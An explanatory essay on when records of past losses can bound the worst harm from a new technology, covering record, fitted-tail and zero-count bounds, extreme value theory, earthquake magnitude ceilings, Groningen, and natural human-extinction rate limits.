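# When past losses can and cannot bound the worst harm from a new technology

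## The argument from past losses and its three forms

The argument from past losses is that a new technology is unlikely to do much more harm than earlier technologies, accidents and disasters have done. Engineers reason this way about floods, and insurers about car crashes. People also often use the argument to answer warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) or an engineered virus could kill a large part of humanity.

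Defenders of the argument point out that people have invented thousands of tools, machines, drugs and weapons since they took up farming. Some of these inventions killed millions, but none has killed a large share of the human race. Defenders therefore ask for strong evidence from anyone who expects the next invention to do so. A plausible story about how the disaster might unfold is not enough for them, because such stories are easy to make up.

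Careful people like this demand because it limits the influence of a good story. Each extra detail tends to make a story more convincing, although it makes the whole story less probable. Nobody can make a count of similar cases more convincing by adding detail. The method also works in everyday business. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers predict a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. The answer might shift by 20% or so with the choice of data, but that is good enough for an insurance company.

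A rule of "it will be fine" is also right nearly all the time, which makes it useful but easy to trust too much. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* discusses a doctor who tells every patient that it is nothing and to take two aspirin. At two patients an hour over a forty-year career, she sees 160,000 people, and Mowshowitz reckons she is right more than 99.99% of the time. At exactly 99.99%, she would still have sent home sixteen people who were seriously ill. Her excellent record is no use to those sixteen, because she would have given them the same advice whatever they had.

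### Loss distributions and their tails

A **loss** is the harm done by one event, measured in deaths, money or share of a population. The **loss distribution** of a hazard describes how often losses of each size occur, and its **tail** covers the rare, largest ones. Statisticians usually describe a tail by its **exceedance probability**, the chance that a loss is larger than a stated size. If 100 of 10,000 industrial accidents killed more than ten people, the exceedance probability at ten deaths is 1%.

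The effect of one extreme case on a total varies greatly by subject. Adding the tallest man ever measured, at 2.72 metres, to a thousand adults with an average height of 1.7 metres raises their combined height by less than 0.2%. But removing the Second World War from a list of the twentieth century's wars lowers the total deaths by tens of millions. War deaths have a **heavy tail**, meaning that the frequency of losses falls so slowly with size that a few events can account for most of the total. With a heavy tail, the average of the losses so far is a poor guide, because the event that will dominate the average may not have happened yet.

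Insurance works best where losses are small, numerous and independent. A company that covers 10,000 houses against fire can expect roughly the same number of fires each year. Earthquake cover is harder, because one earthquake can damage thousands of houses on the same day. Losses that strike many victims at once because they share a cause are called **correlated losses**. Before an earthquake, an earthquake insurer's accounts would look much like those of an insurer in a region without earthquakes.

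Any inference from old losses to new ones also requires the process behind them to stay the same. A process is **stationary** if its loss distribution does not change over time. A **regime change** is a change in the process, after which the old records describe a different distribution from the current one. For example, after a city paves over its marshes, its earlier flood records no longer describe the distribution of its flood losses.

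A **reference class** is the set of past cases to which someone compares a new case, and a **base rate** is how often an outcome occurred in that class. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counted eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year.

### Three claims that sound alike

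People who argue from past losses may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them in debate without noticing.

The boldest form is the **record bound**, the claim that future losses will not exceed the largest past loss, or not by much. Suppose a town has fifty years of flood records and builds its wall to the height of the highest flood. Even if nothing about the river changes, the highest flood of the whole century is as likely to come in the next fifty years as in the last fifty, so there is an even chance that the wall will prove too low. How far a new record exceeds the old one depends on the tail of the distribution. A new record for human height will beat the old one by a few centimetres at most, whereas a new record in a heavy-tailed process can be several times the old one. The record bound can therefore fail without any regime change, and it gives no probability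 that it will.

The **fitted-tail bound** is a more careful form of the argument. The analyst accepts that losses larger than any on record are possible, fits a curve to the recorded losses, and uses it to estimate a small probability for extreme ones. If just one of the 10,000 accidents killed more than a hundred people, the exceedance probability falls from one in a hundred at ten deaths to one in ten thousand at a hundred deaths, a hundredfold drop for a tenfold rise in size. If this pattern, called a power law, continues, the chance that an accident kills more than a million people is one in a trillion.

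Such a number is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the pattern continuing across four more tenfold steps for which there are no data. If the probability falls about thirtyfold at each of those steps, the answer is a hundred times larger, and an analyst cannot determine which slope is right from a single accident above a hundred deaths. The type of curve is also uncertain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi and colleagues re-examined data sets in which other researchers had seen power laws. In Shalizi's account, quoted in the Language Log post *One law to rule them all?*, they could reject the power law in seven cases but could rule out a rival curve, the log-normal, in only one. The log-normal falls faster at very large sizes, so choosing the wrong curve can change the estimate for an extreme loss by a very large factor. Extrapolation does sometimes work. Narayanan and Kapoor,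 who distrust most estimates of extinction risk, make an exception for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and the process is purely physical.

The **zero-count bound** is an upper limit on the rate of a feared event, inferred from the fact that it has never happened. Suppose a ferry company has made 300 crossings without a sinking. If one crossing in a hundred ended in a sinking, the chance of 300 safe crossings in a row would be only about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. The rate could still be zero or one in 200, and the record does not show how many people would drown in a sinking.

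The zero-count bound is hard to apply to technology as a whole because it is unclear what counts as a "crossing". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. An anonymous forum post, *a toy model for technological existential risk*, quantifies this comparison using Laplace's law of succession, an eighteenth-century rule for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency. Under this rule, after *n* draws without a black ball, the chance of a black ball on the next draw is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of at least one in the next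 *m* draws is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The post then applied the formula to the coming century, with four ideas of what counts as a draw:

| One draw from the urn | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since the start of farming | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year lived by one person since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
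| A billion dollars of economic output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The history is the same in every row, with no catastrophes. The 90% is not a credible estimate. One commenter objected that Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high because it rules out an urn with no black balls, and the post itself warns against taking the model literally. But the exercise does show that a clean record is reassuring only if the future contains few trials compared with the past. The comfortable version of the argument takes this for granted, and it stops being true when invention speeds up.

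The observation that "nothing like that has ever happened" can support a limit on how often such an event happens. People regularly infer a limit on how bad the event would be as well, but the observation cannot support that conclusion by itself.

### Induction and the choice of a reference class

David Hume observed in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that all conclusions from experience assume that "the future will be conformable to the past". Experience cannot prove that assumption, because any such proof would have to rely on it. He also thought that nobody could have discovered the explosion of gunpowder by reasoning alone. This counts equally against confident forecasts of catastrophe and of safety for an untried technology.

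Bertrand Russell gave the best-known form of this warning in the chapter *On Induction* of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day, and the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him, until the day he wrings its neck. A zero-count bound on the chicken's risk would have been at its lowest that morning. Russell still accepted learning from experience, but he wrote that probability is always relative to certain data and that further data can change it greatly. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should hold that expectation loosely if they also know that colour varies within many animal species. The chicken did not know why farmers feed chickens. For a new technology, the equivalent knowledge is what mechanism kept earlier losses small and whether it still operates.

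Hume and Russell asked whether the past is a guide at all. Someone who is sure that it is still faces the more practical problem of deciding which part of the past to use. John Venn raised this problem in 1866, and it is now known as the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the classes have different base rates. Suppose an insurer's new client smokes and also runs marathons, and that in one year eight in a thousand smokers of the client's age die, but only two in a thousand runners. The insurer cannot tell from these figures alone which rate applies to the client. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Where two classes overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap, he thought the only course was to collect some. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every main theory of probability, including those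 that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

Insurers can manage this problem because they make so many predictions. If two ways of grouping clients give different death rates for the same ten thousand people, insurers can see after a few years of deaths which grouping predicted worse. A single unprecedented event allows no such correction, and rival classes can then give very different answers. Scott Alexander's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives two such classes for AI. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, so the base rate for AI doing so is about 0%. But on about a dozen occasions a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time, according to Alexander, the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate is about 100%. Alexander reports that readers of the forum LessWrong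 call this exchange "reference class tennis" and refuse to take part in it.

Whether the record is clean depends on whose losses it includes. Bostrom notes that no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, but that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, European ships and weapons could count as a black ball. Counting the harm that inventions did to any society, rather than only to their inventors, therefore gives several such cases instead of none.

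Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class, and they use this to argue against forecasters who put its probability at 10%. If they are right, the base rate of zero is unsupported too.

### What any bound from past losses depends on

Before trusting a limit of this kind, a reader needs to know how heavy the tail is. The record bound depends almost entirely on this, and the fitted-tail bound is only as good as the evidence about the tail's shape. The reader also needs to ask whether the process that produced the old losses will produce the new ones, since a regime change can invalidate all three bounds at once. The last question is whether the reference class is the right one, or at least whether the answer would still hold for another reasonable class.

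The record may be incomplete. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) describes how records of natural hazards lose information at both ends. Instruments miss the smallest events, and an analyst who overlooks this will fit the wrong curve. The size of the system also limits how large an event can be, so an analyst who ignores that limit will predict disasters that cannot occur.

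Records of survival can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Suppose the risk of extinction had been 10% a year for the past 250 years. Humanity would almost certainly be gone, but any survivors who applied Laplace's rule to their 250 years without extinction would put the risk for the next year at about 0.4%. One reply is that the chance of surviving those 250 years would have been about four in a trillion, so the fact that people are here is strong evidence against so high a risk. Whether survivors may use their own survival as evidence in this way is disputed. The problem is much smaller for losses that leave witnesses, and historians and statisticians can check how complete those records are.

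## What the mathematics of extremes allows

### Limits that need no model

Losses are **exchangeable** if every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The chance of a new record then depends only on the number of losses, whatever their distribution. The largest of *n* + 1 losses is equally likely to be in any position, so after *n* losses, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/(*n* + 1). After 99 losses, the chance is 1%. The chance that at least one of the next *m* losses beats the record is *m*/(*n* + *m*). This is one half when *m* equals *n*, so a town's next fifty years have an even chance of bringing a higher flood than its last fifty.

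Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence, but a trend violates it. If a river's floods grow larger each decade, the largest is more likely to come late, and the formula underestimates the chance of a new record.

A similar calculation covers events that have never happened. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit on the rate, since at any higher rate, *n* trials would pass without the event less than one time in twenty. This rule gives the 1% limit for the ferry company with 300 safe crossings. The company would need three million safe crossings to show by the same rule that its rate of sinkings is below one in a million.

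Del Castillo and Puig (2025) show in *Evaluating Probabilities Without Model Risk* that the probability that a new loss exceeds the largest of *n* independent losses is also below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. After 1,000 losses, an analyst can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of future losses will exceed the largest so far.

All these limits concern only how often losses set a new record, so any limit on the size of that record requires an assumption about the tail of the loss distribution.

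### The generalised Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. Its most useful result for past losses is a theorem from the 1970s. For most distributions that statisticians use, the losses above a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, however different the distributions are lower down. Statisticians call this family the **generalised Pareto distribution**. In the form that Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) use in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, with slightly different symbols, the chance that a loss *X* already above the threshold *u* exceeds it by more than *y* is:

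P(*X* − *u* > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The **scale parameter** σ (sigma) has the same units as the loss and governs how large a typical excess over the threshold is. The **shape parameter** ξ (xi) governs how quickly the chance shrinks as *y* grows, and its sign determines what kind of tail the losses have:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Far out it behaves like a power law with **tail exponent** α = 1/ξ, so a tenfold rise in size divides the exceedance probability by 10^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail.
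- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ), an exponential tail. Each further step of σ divides the probability by the same factor, about 2.7.
- If ξ is negative, the expression in brackets reaches zero when *y* = −σ/ξ. No loss can then exceed *u* − σ/ξ, which lies above *u* because ξ is negative.

Only a negative ξ yields a ceiling. Anyone who claims that losses cannot exceed a certain size is therefore claiming that ξ is negative, and there are seldom enough data to establish this. With a threshold of $10 million and a σ of $5 million, the ceiling is $30 million if ξ = −0.25. If ξ = 0, about 2% of the losses above the threshold exceed $30 million, and if ξ = 0.25, about 6% do. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds $110 million is about one in 500 million for ξ = 0 and one in 1,300 for ξ = 0.25. An analyst with fifty losses above the threshold could hardly tell these cases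 apart. If the true ξ is zero, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.14, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a ξ anywhere between roughly −0.28 and 0.28.

Analysts justify extrapolation by a property called threshold stability. If the excesses over one threshold follow a generalised Pareto curve, the excesses over any higher threshold follow another with the same ξ but a different scale, which grows with the threshold when ξ is positive. For a pure power law with α = 2, losses above $1 million average $2 million, and losses above $1 billion average $2 billion. With a heavy tail, the expected margin by which a new record loss exceeds the old one grows in proportion to the old record, though people tend to imagine a narrow margin. Padoan and Rizzelli add that the curve is only an approximation at any finite threshold, so an analyst who treats it as exact will be too confident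 in the answer.

### Infinite means and averages that run low

When α is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution is infinite. With α = 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, so each tenfold band of sizes adds the same amount to the mean, and the total grows without limit. Real hazards cannot do infinite harm, so an infinite mean indicates that the true average depends on the largest possible loss, which may be far larger than any on record. Analysts of war deaths, for example, use a transform that caps the losses at the world's population.

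Everyday losses such as those from power cuts can also have heavy tails. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) examined outage records from five American electricity utilities and measured each event by the minutes of supply lost per customer. Three utilities had tail exponents of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.83, which imply infinite means, and the other two had exponents of 1.07 and 1.44. They assumed a ceiling equal to a month without power for every customer, which makes all the means finite. Even so, estimating the yearly total from large events with a standard error of 10% would take between 18,000 and 370,000 such events, or roughly 450 to 5,000 years of data at the recorded rates. With a log-normal curve under the same ceiling, the utility with the lightest tail would need only 800 events, or about twenty years of data, but the three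 with the heaviest tails would still need at least 46,000 events.

Insurers face the same problem. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) discusses a set of marine liability claims for which estimates of ξ ranged from 0.8 to 1.1, so it was doubtful whether the claims had a finite mean.

Even when the mean is finite, the average of a heavy-tailed record usually falls below it. Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 1.1. The largest of 100 losses will typically be about 66 times the smallest possible loss, but about two-thirds of the true mean comes from losses larger than that. With 10,000 losses, about 43% of the mean still comes from losses larger than the typical maximum. The sample average is unbiased, because a few records contain a huge loss that pushes their average far above the true mean. Most records contain no such loss, so most analysts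 who rely on the average will underestimate the mean. Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that most standard statistical methods rest on theorems designed for thin tails, and that analysts have to adapt or abandon these methods when the tail is heavy.

### How far the next loss may exceed the record

For a power-law tail, the record and the exponent together give an exact answer. The next loss has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of beating the record. If it does, the chance that it exceeds *k* times the record is *k*^(−α), because a power law has the same form above every threshold. The chance that the next loss exceeds *k* times the record is therefore *k*^(−α)/(*n* + 1). With 99 losses on record and *k* = 10, the results are:

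| Tail exponent α | Chance that the next loss exceeds ten times the record | Chance that at least one of the next 99 losses does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 316 | 24% |

The chance of a new record is 1% in all four cases, but the chance of a loss at least ten times the old record varies by a factor of more than 300. Over a future as long as the past, the record bound is a fair rule of thumb when α = 3, but when α = 0.5 the worst loss exceeds it at least tenfold about a quarter of the time.

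The largest loss also depends on exposure. In a power-law record of *n* losses, the typical maximum grows as *n*^(1/α). Ten times as many losses raise it about threefold with α = 2, tenfold with α = 1, and a hundredfold with α = 0.5. With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in the number of losses adds the same fixed amount to the maximum. Suppose a type of machine spreads from a thousand sites to a hundred thousand, and its accidents follow a power law with α = 1. Its worst accident will then typically be a hundred times as large, although no site has become more dangerous. An observer could easily mistake this for a regime change, but it would be worse to treat the record from the first thousand sites as a limit for all hundred thousand.

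### How growth produces heavy tails

Heavy tails are common partly because many kinds of harm grow by multiplying. If a forest fire doubles in area every hour, and firefighters have a 50% chance of stopping it each hour, it has about a one in a thousand chance of burning for ten hours and growing about a thousandfold. It has about a one in a million chance of burning for twenty hours and growing about a millionfold. The fire's final size therefore follows a power law with α = 1, even though twenty hours is not an extraordinary time for a fire to burn.

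If something grows at a constant rate *g* and has a constant rate *s* of being stopped, its final size exceeds *x* times its starting size only if the growth lasts longer than ln(*x*)/*g*. The chance of that is e^(−*s* ln(*x*)/*g*), which equals *x*^(−*s*/*g*), a power law with α = *s*/*g*. An exponential distribution of durations thus becomes a heavy-tailed distribution of sizes. Ahmad and Dobson use the same relation in reverse by taking the logarithm of the minutes lost in each large power cut, which turns the heavy tail into an exponential one. About 200 large events are enough to estimate the resulting index with a standard error of 10%.

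The tail thus depends on how fast the fire grows relative to how fast firefighters respond. If the fire doubles every half-hour and the firefighters are no quicker, α falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of a thousandfold fire rises from about one in a thousand to about one in 32. The median final size only doubles, so someone who watched ordinary fires would see them get modestly worse, while the chance of a very large one had risen about thirtyfold.

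A fire cannot keep growing at a constant rate forever, because it runs out of forest. The response may also get stronger as the harm grows. Albrecher and Beirlant describe a similar effect in insurance, where insurers inspect the largest claims more closely, so the far tail can be thinner than the mid-sized claims suggest. Policy limits and the total value of the buildings in an area put a hard ceiling on other claims. An insurer can read that ceiling from a contract or a property register instead of inferring it from past losses.

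### Why an earthquake catalogue rarely reveals its own ceiling

Engineers and insurers want to know the largest earthquake a region can produce, and seismologists have spent decades trying to infer it from the record of past earthquakes. A limit must exist because faults have a finite size. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, an empirical rule, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Each increase also means about 32 times as much energy, so earthquake energy follows a power law with α of about two-thirds. With that exponent and no upper limit, the mean energy would be infinite.

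A ceiling is hard to detect because it affects only the rarest events. Suppose a region has had 100 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, none of which reached 9. Under a law with no ceiling, about one in a hundred would reach 9, and the chance of seeing none among 100 would be 37%. The absence of a magnitude 9 is therefore very weak evidence that one cannot happen. By the 3/*n* rule, seismologists would need about 300 such earthquakes, none reaching 9, to reject that law with 95% confidence. They would need even more to distinguish a ceiling of 9 from one of 9.5.

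Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) showed more generally in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude* that, at any level of confidence, there is some chance that an earthquake catalogue will give no finite upper limit for the maximum magnitude. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs, do not solve this problem, because the analyst has to set an upper bound beforehand and the result depends heavily on that choice.

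Japan has perhaps the best catalogue of large earthquakes in the world. Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, counted 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 there between the years 684 and 2012. At confidence levels above about 93%, this catalogue gives no finite upper limit on magnitude. They also studied north-western Switzerland and parts of the neighbouring countries, a region with few earthquakes and four nuclear power plants. For each zone in the region, they compared the lowest and highest upper limits that an expert group had proposed. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 500 to 3,700 years of observation, depending on the zone.

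On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan and the tsunami it caused killed nearly 20,000 people. The official hazard map had put the maximum for the area at about 7.7, so the earthquake released more than a hundred times the energy of the largest one expected. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) traces the error partly to a model that divides a fault into segments and limits the largest earthquake on each one by its length or its known history. When the known history sets the limit, the model is a record bound. Kagan and Jackson fitted a curve to the region's earthquakes from 1977 to 2010 to estimate its corner magnitude, the point beyond which large earthquakes become much rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts. They estimated that it was above about 8.2, which would have ruled out the official maximum, but the data set no upper limit on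 it.

Kagan and Jackson obtained an upper limit by also using physics. Tectonic plates move past each other at rates that geologists can measure, and earthquakes must account for much of that movement. At their observed frequency, small and medium earthquakes account for only part of it, so larger ones must make up the difference. This calculation gives a corner magnitude of 9.0 to 9.7 for all the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. The method is far from precise, since doubling one input can shift the result by about 0.6. Kagan's earlier estimates by the same method, 8.5 to 8.7, were too low but much closer than 7.7.

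Seismologists disagree about how much this extra information adds. Holschneider and colleagues argue that satellite measurements of ground movement cover the same short period as the earthquake catalogue and give much the same information. Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing*, are also doubtful about other proxies for earthquakes. The objection about short periods is weaker for rates of plate movement that geologists infer from much longer periods, and Holschneider and colleagues accept that long-term geological data could help.

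For many purposes, it is enough to answer the easier question of how large an event to expect within a set period. Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, estimated this for earthquakes over periods such as the lifetime of a building. The catalogue contains enough data for such an estimate, because the estimate does not depend on the behaviour of earthquakes so rare that nobody has recorded one. It applies only to the chosen period, and it leaves a stated chance of a larger earthquake.

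The gas field under the Dutch province of Groningen shows the same difficulty in a man-made hazard. Extraction began in 1963, and small earthquakes began in 1986. In 1995 the Dutch meteorological institute estimated that the largest possible earthquake there would have a magnitude of 3.3. It raised the estimate to 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004. In 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 damaged houses. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) applied nine statistical methods to 250 of the field's earthquakes and found some evidence of an upper limit. All nine estimates of that limit lay between 3.61 and 3.80.

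This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods add only a small margin to the largest recorded magnitude. One adds the gap between the largest and second-largest earthquakes. When Beirlant and colleagues simulated data with a true ceiling of 4.5, eight of the nine methods underestimated it on average. Experts at a 2016 workshop proposed ceilings from 3.8 to 5.0. They also thought a magnitude of up to 7.25 was possible if gas extraction set off a natural fault, though they had no evidence that it could.

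### Allowing for a change in the process

A triggered natural earthquake would come from a different process, and no curve fitted to the small earthquakes describes it. An analyst who is unsure which process is at work has to average over the possibilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give the formula for a closely related problem in *Probing the Improbable*. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the statement that the argument for its low probability is sound, then:

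P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader might think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The reader should then put the overall chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

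The same formula applies when the underlying process may have changed (a regime change). Suppose the old record implies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the process has changed and the probability is now 10%. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in a thousand. The old record hardly affects this result, which would still be about one in a thousand if the record had implied one in a billion.

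Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an estimate can generally lower the risk as easily as raise it, but they argue that this hardly matters for a very small estimate, since almost any alternative figure would be higher. Although every argument might contain a mistake, they do not think such calculations are hopeless, because a second, independent argument for safety makes it less likely that both are wrong.

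Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which implies that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, even though a mistake can kill. These rates come from other kinds of work and are only a rough guide to errors in risk analysis, but they make it hard to trust a calculated chance of one in a billion.

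The formula's weakness is that someone has to supply the chance of a change and the danger that would follow. Changing those figures from 1% and 10% to 0.01% and 1% lowers the answer from one in a thousand to two in a million. The formula is still useful for deciding what to investigate. When there is a 1% chance that the process has changed, evidence about whether it has can improve the estimate substantially, but fitting a curve more precisely to old losses cannot improve it much.

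Uncertainty about the tail exponent has the same effect. In the example with 99 past losses, suppose an analyst assigns a 90% probability to α = 3 and a 10% probability to α = 1. The chance that the next loss exceeds ten times the record is then about one in 9,200, nearly eleven times what it would be if α were known to be 3, and almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that α = 1.

### Recent bounds and their assumptions

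Del Castillo and Puig tried to limit the size of a new record without choosing a curve. They started from Markov's inequality, under which the chance that a loss exceeds a given size is at most the mean loss divided by that size. They replaced the mean with the part of it that comes from the largest losses, which they estimated as the record divided by *n*, the number of past losses. The chance that the next loss exceeds *k* times the record is then at most about 1/(*nk*). For 99 losses and *k* = 10, the bound is one in 990.

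Del Castillo and Puig applied the method to 2,013 trading days of the Dow Jones share index, from 2015 to 2022, in which the worst daily loss was about 14%. The bound implies that a daily loss of more than 20% should happen at most about once every twelve years. Three curves fitted to the same data gave intervals of 47, 71 and 175 years. The bound is more cautious than these estimates, and using it doesn't require choosing between the curves.

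The bound's main assumption is that the mean loss is finite. If the mean is infinite, as it is when the tail exponent α is 0.5, the true chance that the next loss after 100 exceeds ten times the record is one in 316, about three times the bound. At a hundred times the record, the true chance is ten times the bound. Past losses cannot prove that the mean is finite, and three of Ahmad and Dobson's five utilities had exponents below 1. The basic bound is also an estimate, so it can be too low by chance. For the chance of exceeding the record itself, it holds in only about 63% of samples, and del Castillo and Puig have to triple it to reach 95%.

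Padoan and Rizzelli improve the forecasts that analysts draw from the generalised Pareto curve. Their predictive intervals give a range in which the next loss above a threshold should fall with a stated probability. The intervals allow for both errors in the estimated curve and the randomness of the next loss, whereas an estimate of a single extreme level allows only for errors in the curve. They prove that the probability of an interval containing the next loss approaches the stated probability as the number of losses grows. The proof requires the losses to be independent, or to follow a simple linear pattern over time, and the tail to be smooth enough for the curve to fit.

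Both methods also require the next loss to come from the same process as the earlier ones, so an analyst must separately add the chance that the process changes. If the process is stable, the number of past losses is enough to bound how often a new loss will exceed the largest so far. Reliably bounding the size of that new loss requires evidence from outside the loss data that the distribution has a light tail or a maximum, such as a physical budget, a contract or a count of the people exposed.

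## Natural hazards that records can bound

The argument from past losses works best for asteroids, volcanic eruptions and solar storms. These hazards endangered people long before anyone kept records, and scientists can study some of them without waiting for losses.

### The length of human survival

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its rate by counting cases. Adding up the risks from known natural dangers could miss a danger that nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead asked how high the yearly risk from all natural causes could have been before humanity's survival to date became too unlikely to believe. They treated each year as a trial and calculated a zero-count bound.

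Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed a constant extinction rate μ (mu) per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species. The probability of surviving *t* years is then e^(−μ*t*). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in a million a year, the chance of lasting that long is 82%, but at one in 10,000 it is about one in 500 million. The **likelihood** of a rate is the probability of what actually happened, in this case survival to the present, if that rate is correct. They compared the likelihood of each rate with that of a very low rate of one in 100 million a year.

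A rate of one in 87,000 makes human survival a tenth as probable as the very low rate does, and a rate of one in 14,000 makes it a millionth as probable. The 3/*n* rule, with its 95% standard, would put the limit at about one in 67,000. The limits become stricter if the record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate with a relative likelihood of one tenth | Yearly rate with a relative likelihood of one millionth |
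|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual risk of one in 87,000 amounts to about 0.1% over a century. Choosing a row means choosing a reference class, since the two-million-year record helps only if earlier human species faced much the same risk as ours.

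Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then looked for evidence that could have contradicted their limits. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species in a typical year, a yearly chance of about one in 560,000 for each species. That is well below both limits based on 200,000 years of survival, but somewhat above the one-in-870,000 limit for the whole genus. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the median for human-like species is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

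Large volcanic eruptions were the hardest hazard to reconcile with the one-in-87,000 limit. One estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens every 17,000 years, which would exceed the limit if each one threatened to wipe out humanity. But the largest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most species of great ape also show no sign of a population collapse at that time.

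The limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, man-made climate change and engineered diseases. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and the same calculation with *t* = 80 can only limit the risk to one in 35 a year. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of those odds would imply an extinction risk of one in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the loosest limit on natural risks.

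If modern life has made a natural danger worse, the bound on the old risk still shows how much the risk would have to have grown to reach a given estimate. Anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease at one in 1,000 has to explain how travel, crowding or something else multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest limit.

### Asteroids

Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for asteroids because small impacts are common and the process is purely physical. At a given speed, an asteroid's impact energy is proportional to its mass, so it grows with the cube of the diameter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometre across, and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 kilometres across. Impacts at the larger size are a twelfth as frequent and have 125 times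 the energy, which implies a tail exponent of about 0.5 for impact energy.

That exponent is rough, because the two estimates come from different studies, but the tail is clearly heavy. A bound based on past impacts would be almost useless here. The largest impact in modern times, over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, probably involved an object 50 to 60 metres across. A 5-kilometre asteroid at the same speed would have more than half a million times as much energy.

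Astronomers can bound the risk of an asteroid impact well, because the asteroids that could hit Earth in the next century are already in orbit, and telescopes can find them. Surveys have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across, and none of these is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Astronomers can also estimate how many they have missed. If nine out of ten large asteroids found in a new search are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90% complete.

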